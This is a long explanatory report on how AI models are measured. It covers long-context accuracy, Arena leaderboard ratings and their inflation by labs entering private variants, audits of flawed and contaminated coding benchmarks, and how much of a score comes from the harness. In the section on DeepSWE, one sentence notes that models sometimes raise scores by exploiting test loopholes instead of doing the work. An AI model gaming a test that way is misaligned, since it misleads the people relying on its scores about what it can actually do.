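| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens | Accuracy at 128,000 tokens |
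|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next | 80 | 3 | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 480 | 35 | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 22 | 90.2% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 17 | 86.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 405 | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 17 | 68.3% | 49.9% |

The most accurate of the six has the fewest parameters by either count. Age explains part of this, since Llama 3.1 is more than a year older than Qwen3 Next. Size still matters within a family of the same age, as clock speed did among Pentium 4s. At the shorter length, Llama 3.1 scored 54% with 8 billion parameters and 70% with 70 billion. People who run open models themselves can still use the total parameter count to judge what hardware they need.

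### From 2,048 tokens to a million

Customers have a clearer reason to care about context windows than about parameter counts, because a model can't answer questions about a contract that doesn't fit in its window. GPT-3 accepted 2,048 tokens, according to Plannotator, a software vendor. OpenAI offered a 32,000-token version of GPT-4 in June 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 2 accepted 100,000 tokens a month later. Claude 2.1 accepted 200,000 that November.

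In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 with a context window of 128,000 tokens for everyone and a million for selected customers, and said it had tested 10 million in research. Google was soon selling a 2-million-token version. Meta claimed 10 million for Llama 4 Scout on 5 April 2025, and nine days later OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which accepts just over a million. Epoch AI calculates that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023.

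Some of that growth benefited users. Willison quotes Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's document tool NotebookLM, as saying that the tool could take in about 1,500 words when the team began in 2022 and 1.5 million two years later. Johnson thought the public had underrated this change more than any other in AI.

Anthropic did not race to sell longer context windows. In March 2024 it said that all three Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but it continued to sell them with a 200,000-token window. It offered a million-token window more widely only in August 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4, and only to customers who had bought at least $400 of credits.

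The growth has since stopped. If windows had kept growing 30-fold a year from Scout's 10 million, the longest would now hold almost 3 billion tokens. The leading labs instead offer windows of about a million. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million for Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and 200,000 for the small Haiku 4.5. According to Google's *Long context*, many Gemini models accept a million or more, and the guide site AI Toolbox (2026) gives 1,048,576 for the Gemini 4 models.

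Labs have also reduced their context windows. Google cut its largest from 2 million tokens to 1 million with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It promised that 2 million was "coming soon," according to FutureSearch's *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026), but the finished model still had 1 million. OpenAI went from just over a million tokens with GPT-4.1 to 400,000 with GPT-5.2. eWeek still put the smaller figure in its headline, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. By late 2026 the figure was less prominent in advertising. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices and more than a dozen benchmark results but doesn't mention the context window.

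### How much of the window a customer gets

An advertised context window covers the model's output as well as the customer's input. GPT-6 Astra's million-token window allows at most 922,000 tokens of input, because OpenAI reserves 128,000 for output. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports that every 320,000-token request to GPT-5.4-mini returned an error, although OpenAI discloses a 400,000-token window for that model. The reason is probably the same, since reserving 128,000 tokens for output would limit input to 272,000.

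A company can also offer less than the model supports. *You don't need long context* (2026) therefore defines the window's size as the amount a service will process in one request, whether the limit comes from the model or from how the provider runs it. AI Toolbox reports that Gemini app users get 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest plan and a million only on the higher ones. Android Authority compared Google's advertising to that of an internet provider that promotes a fast connection without clearly mentioning its slow uploads.

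Filling a context window is expensive. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra but doubles the rate for the whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens. A 272,000-token prompt costs $2.72 and the longest one allowed costs $18.44, so 3.4 times as much text costs 6.8 times as much. Anthropic had a similar surcharge until March 2026, when it announced a single rate for all prompt lengths in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. A 900,000-token prompt to Opus 4.6 then cost $4.50. The change made the window more useful to customers without changing its advertised size.

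Long prompts take a lot of computation partly because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples that part of the work. *Cascadia* measured this on its eleven computers, which read short prompts at about 54 tokens per second. At that speed a 128,000-token prompt would take about 40 minutes to read, but the system had still not produced a word when the six-hour limit ran out. Inkling itself can accept a million tokens. Data centers are far faster than eleven personal computers, but the work grows with prompt length in the same way.

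Few tasks need the largest context windows. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested a Qwen model on programming problems with windows of different sizes. Results improved as the window grew from 20,480 tokens, but at 262,144 tokens fewer than 1% of the tasks hit the limit. Each run was limited to eight minutes, however, and a programming agent that works for days will fill any window. OpenAI handles long jobs with software around the model. According to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's coding tool Codex used to summarize the work whenever the window filled, which could leave out details. Astra can now keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows.

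### Why accuracy falls with length

Language models use a mechanism called attention, which scores every earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. If the passage with the answer has score s and the others have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the passage's share is

eˢ ÷ (eˢ + eˢ¹ + eˢ² + …)

If the passage contributes 1,000 to this sum and each of 32,000 irrelevant tokens contributes 0.01, the passage gets 1,000 ÷ 1,320, or 76%, of the attention. Adding a similar passage that contributes 900 lowers the share to 45%, and five such passages lower it to 17%. In this example, a few similar passages reduce the share more than thousands of irrelevant tokens do.

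Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether five small models could find one sentence hidden in a text. The sentence might give the river's secret code as 4821, and the text ended by asking for the code. When the rest of the text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, the one model tested at 32,000 tokens, the greatest length, still answered almost perfectly. When the rest was sentences of the same form, some giving a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The share of attention on the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' errors, while length explained at most 8%. The models had 3 billion parameters or fewer and did one artificial task, so the result may not carry over to large models.

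Other evidence suggests that longer input by itself reduces accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated text between a problem and its question. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters could still recite the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, yet its accuracy fell by 24%. Blank spaces also reduced accuracy, by amounts that varied widely between models. On the MMLU exam, 30,000 blank tokens lowered GPT-4o's score by one point and Claude 3.5's by about 68.

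Du and colleagues also hid the filler from the model's attention, and accuracy still dropped. Liu objects that hiding tokens leaves a long gap of a kind that did not occur in the model's training. In his retrieval test, the score fell 46 points when the filler was hidden but did not fall when it was visible. But he also found that blank spaces lowered MMLU scores, with 4,096 tokens of them reducing one model's score from 59% to 36%. Competing passages probably explain most failures to find a fact, and length may separately impair reasoning.

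The designer of a long-context test can get a good or bad result by choosing the filler text, and the prompt also affects the score. Anthropic found in 2023 that Claude 2.1 scored only 27% on questions about one sentence buried in a long text, but 98% when the prompt started the model's answer with a phrase about finding the most relevant sentence.

### Tests at the advertised length

Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, designed his test to resemble a business asking about its own files. He filled a database with invented facts and generated documents from it, so he knew every right answer and no model could have seen the documents. Some questions needed one document, some needed facts from many, and some were traps about people or things that didn't exist. He ran each model eight times at each of four settings and reported its results at the best setting.

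Roig tested 26 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and 25 were less accurate at the longer length. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points; GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 and Llama 3.3 lost 28.3. The exception, a tiny Llama model, rose from 25% to 29%, which he attributes to noise. All 26 models accept 128,000 tokens, but their accuracy at that length ranged from 21% to 90%, a difference that a buyer comparing only context windows would miss.

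Eleven models were tested up to 200,000 tokens and lost an average of 23.9 points from their starting scores. The drop was sometimes sudden. GLM 4.6 scored 93% at 32,000 tokens, 86% at 128,000 and 38% at 200,000, where it invented answers to 72% of the trap questions. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026) reports a similar drop in a single Qwen model, whose reading-comprehension score nearly halved as its input grew from 40% to 50% of its 128,000-token window.

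Roig's figures reflect harder tasks as well as longer inputs. Longer inputs contained more documents, so questions that required counting across all of them became harder, as they would for a person. Accuracy fell most on those questions. Qwen3 Coder's accuracy on them fell from 93% to 61% between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with a fall from 93% to 82% on single-document questions. Roig also tested only open-weight models, most of them from 2025. But Chroma's *Context Rot* had found declining reliability in 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, so closed models of that time had the problem too.

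### Whether usable length caught up

The gap between advertised and effective context length has narrowed quickly among the best models. Epoch AI used two long-context benchmarks to estimate the input length at which each model still answers 80% of questions correctly. Their effective length rose more than 250-fold in the nine months to June 2025, much faster than their advertised context windows grew. The table shows some of Epoch AI's estimates.

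| Model | Released | Advertised window | Length at 80% accuracy | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 | 0.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,614 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 | 0.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 | 88% |

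Google halved Gemini's context window between the two Gemini rows, while the usable length grew 128-fold. This is the opposite of what the multitask model predicts for a firm competing on one number, and OpenAI's o3 doesn't fit the prediction either. Meta's Scout comes closest, since Meta advertised the longest window in the industry for it, but its accuracy fell below 80% after a few hundred tokens.

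The estimates are very unstable, however. Two entries for the 25 March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro give 122,505 and 13,643 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash also has two entries, evidently with different allowances for reasoning, at 18,442 and 141,892 tokens. A length as short as Scout's also reflects how hard the questions were, since a model that gets more than a fifth of them wrong on a short text has little accuracy left to lose. The general rise is too large to be noise, but noise might explain the ranking of any two models.

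The newest results are much better. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, OpenAI's MRCR test gives the model a long, invented conversation containing several nearly identical requests and asks for the reply to a particular one. With eight such requests, the text contains many of the competing passages that caused Liu's small models to fail. In March 2026 Anthropic published scores for million-token inputs. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists them as 78% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 37% for GPT-5.4 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3% at the same lengths. Astra made no mistakes on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens.

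Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the lasting problems of long context. That looks right for finding a particular passage, but MRCR doesn't test whether a model can add up or reconcile facts from hundreds of documents, where the performance of Roig's models fell the most. The high cost of long prompts also discourages outsiders from running harder tests. *Lost in Context Compaction* reports spending about $800 on one experiment with 220,000-token inputs and judges million-token windows too expensive to try.

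AI labs have begun to compete on needle scores, the common name for results on tests like MRCR, as they competed on context windows in 2024. Anthropic published a comparison of these scores when Opus 4.6 was ahead, and OpenAI's launch table for Astra leaves the cells for other companies' scores blank. Needle scores are a far better guide than window size to what a customer gets from a long document, and they are already close to 100%.

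## What experiments and audits show about AI leaderboard scores

Tests like MRCR have a right answer to every question, but many requests people make of a chatbot don't. Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena, now Arena) relies on users' judgment instead. Since 2023, anyone has been able to type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or call a tie. By early 2025 Arena had become the standard way to compare chatbots, so a high rank was valuable to a lab.

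### How votes become a rating

Counting the share of votes that each model wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports teams and video-game players. It gives each AI model a rating. If one model leads another by d points, its chance of winning a vote between them is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

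A lead of 10 points gives a 51% chance of winning, a lead of 100 gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Arena's operators choose the ratings that best fit all the votes, so they can compare two models that were never paired in a vote. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, they assume that A would beat C 76% of the time.

Ratings have random error because the votes are a sample. Suppose a model collects 1,000 votes against equally good opponents. Its share of wins will typically differ from 50% by √(0.25 ÷ 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. In a close match, one rating point is worth about 0.14 percentage points, so the rating will typically be off by 11 points. With 3,000 votes, the typical error is about 6 points.

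### Entering several models and publishing one

Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some labs were turning this error to their advantage. They examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena allowed companies to test unreleased models under code names and published a score only for the model a company released. In the first three months of 2025, Meta had 27 such private variants on the main leaderboard and Google had 10. Singh and colleagues found none from academic labs.

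Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on Arena. They acknowledge this and say they started the study after noticing that Arena showed users one of their models less often than rival models.

A company gains from entering several variants even if all of them are equally good, because it can publish only the highest score. By chance, a single score lands more than one standard deviation (the typical error) above the model's true rating about 16% of the time. The best of 10 scores does so 82% of the time, since the chance that all 10 fall short is 0.841¹⁰, or 18%. On average, the best of 10 is 1.54 standard deviations above the true rating. The table converts these gains into rating points, using the errors of 11 and 6 points calculated above.

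| Equally good entries | Expected gain from publishing the best, in standard deviations | In points, with 1,000 votes each | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues got much larger gains in a simulation. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the body of the paper reports about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures depend on the spread of the simulated scores. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 variants requires about 27. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated spread was arbitrary. It estimated the real boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the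 table.

Voting error alone can't produce a spread of 27 or 65 points, so the simulated variants must differ in how much voters like them. Real variants differ too, since a lab usually finishes with several candidates that have different strengths. If the true ratings of 10 variants had a standard deviation of 25 points and voting added an error of 11, the best score would be about 42 points above the variants' average. About 35 of those points would be real and 7 would be due to luck.

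LMArena says that finding the better model is a benefit of testing that a good benchmark should provide. This is a fair reply if voters like what customers need. Otherwise, most of the 42 points come from choosing the variant that suits the test, and collecting more votes won't remove them.

Singh and colleagues also ran a live experiment in March 2025, entering the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other companies' models ranked between them. They then compared two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

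LMArena replied, correctly, that the gap between the identical copies was only noise because their error ranges overlapped. Two identical models with errors of about 11 points each would differ by 12 points on average, and these differed by 17. But a ranking orders models even when the gaps between them are noise, so a lab can announce a four-place rise that is due to luck. The 38-point gap between the finalists is harder to attribute to noise, though Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the extremes of those they saw, so a typical gap may be smaller.

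Entering private variants also gives a company more of Arena's data. Cohere could collect 5.9% of the prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment in which a model was trained three times with the same training budget but different amounts of Arena data. Without any Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style requests. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. In the multitask model's terms, training on Arena data improved the measured quality much more than the unmeasured ones.

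LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 requests and uses a language model instead of people to judge the answers. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the real leaderboard, but by Goodhart's law that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. Their result shows that a lab could raise its ArenaHard score by training on Arena data, though the gain on the public leaderboard could be smaller.

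### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case of a model built for the ranking. It went straight to second place on Arena in early April 2025, but users who tried it were puzzled to find it no better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

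Arena's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer. They released more than 2,000 of the votes for public review and added the publicly downloadable version of Maverick to Arena. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had fudged its Llama 4 results, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

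The operators also promised new rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that puts a model on Arena before releasing it must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Arena also marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

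New votes reduce the effect of luck on a score. If a variant gained 17 points by luck over 1,000 votes, and Arena then adds 2,000 new votes to the old ones, only about 6 of those points remain. By then, however, the company will already have announced its rank, and new votes don't correct for a model being tuned to voters' taste.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena still lets companies test several variants, as far as capacity allows, and withdraw them. Its operators say that this policy has been public since March 2024, that any company may use it, and that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Willison found that reply disappointing, because a company that can hide its lower scores still has a reason to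 enter dozens of variants and keep the best.

### Two audits of coding tests

A test with fixed answers doesn't depend on voters' taste, but it can still be unsound. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before the repair. The model must write a fix that passes all of a set of hidden tests, which check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Labs soon quoted their scores on it at nearly every launch.

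The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. To find out why, OpenAI studied 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. To pass one task from a tool called Pylint, a model had to write a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once, and the model had to fix all three after reading about only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

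The 59.4% figure describes only the 138 hard tasks, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applies it to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These added 6.2 percentage points to its score, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months. The tests for one task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a recollection of when the project had introduced the setting.

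OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each, and checked that the questions hadn't given the answers away. All three models could reproduce parts of the original repairs or descriptions from memory. Gemini could reproduce a task's description and repair from its identification number alone.

This is good evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show that any lab trained on the test deliberately. The repairs were public code, which labs train on because it makes models better at programming, so a lab would have had to make an effort to exclude them.

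OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Within eight months the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working under a researcher then judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

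Some tests demanded needless details, and some task descriptions left out what the tests checked or pointed models toward the wrong behavior. The remaining main flaw favored the model, because the tests checked so little that an incomplete repair passed. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks.

Some of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. A model with that score solved about 587 of the 731 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the tasks it solved were broken. Weak tests were the main fault in only 69 broken tasks, so at least 36 of those it solved had a different main fault. The model might have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, or it might have seen the answers. OpenAI found contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, though it was rarer and milder, and no model could recite a complete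 repair.

OpenAI competes for these scores. The Decoder points out that a contaminated test can inflate the scores of rivals, especially open-source models, so OpenAI may benefit from discrediting it. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the company also withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro in the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's findings are still probably sound, because it had helped to make the first test it rejected, its examples implicate its own model, and it named specific tasks that anyone can look up. But OpenAI rejected both coding tests by itself, whereas members of the Transaction Processing Performance Council had to vote to drop a worn-out database test.

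New tests can show that older ones overstated what models can do. In May 2026, Datacurve released DeepSWE, a new set of coding tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that leading models scored within 30 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro but were spread over 70 points on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 led with 70%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% on the old test to zero. VentureBeat suggests contamination as a cause, but a harder test would also push a small model toward zero. Models also sometimes raise their scores by exploiting loopholes in a test instead of doing the work, which makes high scores harder to interpret.

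### How much of the score belongs to the harness

Coding scores also depend on the harness around the model. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran models in Terminus-2, a plain harness that offers only a command line. It ran OpenAI's models again in Codex, the harness OpenAI built for them. The table compares the percentage of tasks each model solved in these runs with the percentage its maker reported.

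| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Reported by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | not run | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | not run | 51.6 |

GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 by about four points in the makers' own figures, but Opus 4.6 won by six points in the plain harness. Both rankings are honest. The Codex figure is more relevant to a buyer who will use GPT-5.4 inside Codex, while a buyer who plans to build their own harness might prefer the plain-harness figure.

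Scale AI deals with this on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, one of its newer tests, by listing the harness beside the model. GPT-5.4 appears twice, with 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in a simpler harness. The board also puts five entries with scores from 31.2 to 40.8 in joint second place, so its rankings don't emphasize small gaps.

The harness mattered most on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out for themselves. The score reflects how few moves a model needs compared with people. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs every model in the same simple harness. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in it, and in July 2026 OpenAI found that this was partly because the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long.

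OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing the old record instead of cutting it raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI already used both settings in its products, so the higher score describes what its customers would get.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September and reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the opening lines of its announcement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that figure for a harness with the two settings, and 62.7% for the standard harness. The higher-scoring run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the other. With its reasoning effort turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the harness with the two settings, far above its best result in the standard one.

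Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9%, from a better harness, with Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. TNW made this comparison and later corrected it. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold rise in two months. In the better harness, Astra needed fewer moves on nearly every level than the median person who completed that level.

OpenAI's 99.9% was also the best of six scores at different effort settings, which ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. The draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the score at the highest effort setting. Choosing the best of the six raised the figure by only about a point because all six were so close to 100%.

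ARC Prize defends its standard harness as a consistent basis for comparing companies, and argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with it. It now publishes both results with labels, much like listing two power ratings for an amplifier and printing the test conditions beside each.

Three other big models came out in the same week as Astra, and their makers' figures are even harder to compare. On DeepSWE, Anthropic reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI 74.1% for Astra. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, explains that companies ran their own new models, often at their best settings, and copied many of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or each other's announcements, so the figures didn't come from one controlled experiment.

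Companies sometimes report different scores for the same model on the same test. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3%. The model was the same, so the two companies must have used different versions of the test, different harnesses or different limits.

Fable 5.1 ranked last on the DeepSWE figures but first in independent testing. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which ran each model in its maker's own harness, Fable 5.1 led the coding index with 70, while Astra scored 67 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored about the same as Astra.

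After launch, OpenAI changed other scores in its announcement besides Astra's hallucination rate. Forlini found the changes (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026), and TNW lists them. OpenAI changed Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics test from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a security test doubled because OpenAI had switched to an effort setting that it doesn't sell. Most of the changes favored Astra, but two raised Anthropic's scores on a medical test.

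OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies state what they changed, which is a more limited version of the audit trail Ganhotra wants for leaderboards. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical. They use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves, which produces the same kind of gain as publishing the best of 10 entries on Arena.

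### The case for benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts nearly all of these criticisms but still argues that benchmarks have worked. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." Statisticians had advised keeping test questions locked away, but researchers put them on the internet and competed on the same ones for years.

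The best-known image test, ImageNet, guided real improvements for nearly a decade, although by Goodhart's law its scores should soon have become useless. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a neural network's victory on ImageNet in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models.

Hardt's best evidence concerns rankings. Models kept much the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a far smaller set of tiny pictures. Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it except in size, and when they trained the important ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Accuracy figures didn't carry over, even between similar datasets, so a score of 80% on one test is little guide to accuracy on another. But a design that did better on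 one test usually did better elsewhere. This was close to the benign case of Goodhart's law, where a high number still marks a good product.

Hardt doesn't extend this defense to language models. Researchers trained the ImageNet models on the same pictures, but each lab trains its language model on its own collection of text, which may accidentally include the test. A weaker model can then outscore a stronger one because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt suggests evening out this difference by giving every model the same extra training on similar questions before the test. Labs also combine many tests into one ranking, and adding a weak model to some of these rankings can change the order of the top models.

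The September launches fit his account. Epoch AI's combined index puts Astra first with 166, against 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis' general index puts Astra level with Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. The leading models stay near the top of each list, but which one comes first depends on who compiles the index. These tests are good enough for a company drawing up a shortlist, but they can't settle a lab's claim to first place.

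Leaderboard scores are more reliable for tracking change over time than for ranking the leaders. METR, an independent evaluator, measures progress in hours of human work instead of a percentage. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on its largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

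The rise in coding scores since 2025 reflects a real improvement, because models that had only memorized old questions would not do well on new and longer ones. Flawed tasks, contamination and favorable test setups can still make particular scores unreliable. METR's tasks are also tests with checkable answers, and labs could eventually tune models to them.

### Whether labs work for the score

Better scores would be a problem if labs got them by neglecting something customers need, but there is little direct evidence about how labs divide their engineers' time. Intel's designers published their calculations and later talked about the pressure to sell chips on clock speed, whereas outsiders mostly have to infer AI labs' priorities from the models and test records.

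Maverick is the strongest evidence. Meta made a version of the model to please voters, entered it in the ranking, and released a different one. Meta spent time on work that raised its score but did nothing for the people who downloaded the model. It is unclear how much time that took, or whether the released model would have been better without it.

The speed of some launches also suggests a race for rank. On 14 November 2024 an experimental Gemini model took first place on Arena. OpenAI took the lead on 20 November with a new version of GPT-4o, and Google regained it the next day with another Gemini model. Singh and colleagues argue that no company develops a new model in a week, so Google must have been testing several at once. That would mean Google was choosing among models for their Arena scores. But Google may have already built the models for other reasons, in which case the race changed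 what it released and when, and had little effect on its research.

The work on ARC-AGI-3 looks better for customers. OpenAI's engineers raised the score by using settings from the company's own products, and published advice that any programmer could follow. John and colleagues describe this kind of effort as improving both the number and the product.

Labs also work on qualities that the top score doesn't measure. On Artificial Analysis' coding index, Astra scored only two points more than GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest effort settings, but it used a third as many tokens. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra, so the tasks cost about the same. Using fewer tokens may still shorten the wait for an answer, and the improvement suggests that OpenAI's engineers cared about more than the score.

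## Remedies tried against score competition in AI

Most scores in a launch announcement come from the company that made the model, so the easiest remedy is to have that company disclose more. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Anyone who publishes a score would also explain how people checked the test, which tasks they removed, which unstated details the grading requires, how contamination was handled, and how much doubt remains. If part of the test is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would report a separate score for that part.

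The separate score matters because contamination can reverse a ranking. Suppose 100 of a test's 500 tasks have leaked. One model solves 95 of those and 220 of the other 400, for a score of 63%. A second model solves 60% of both the leaked and the clean tasks, so it scores three points lower overall but leads by 60% to 55% on the clean ones. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the coding problems most like their training data and those least like it.

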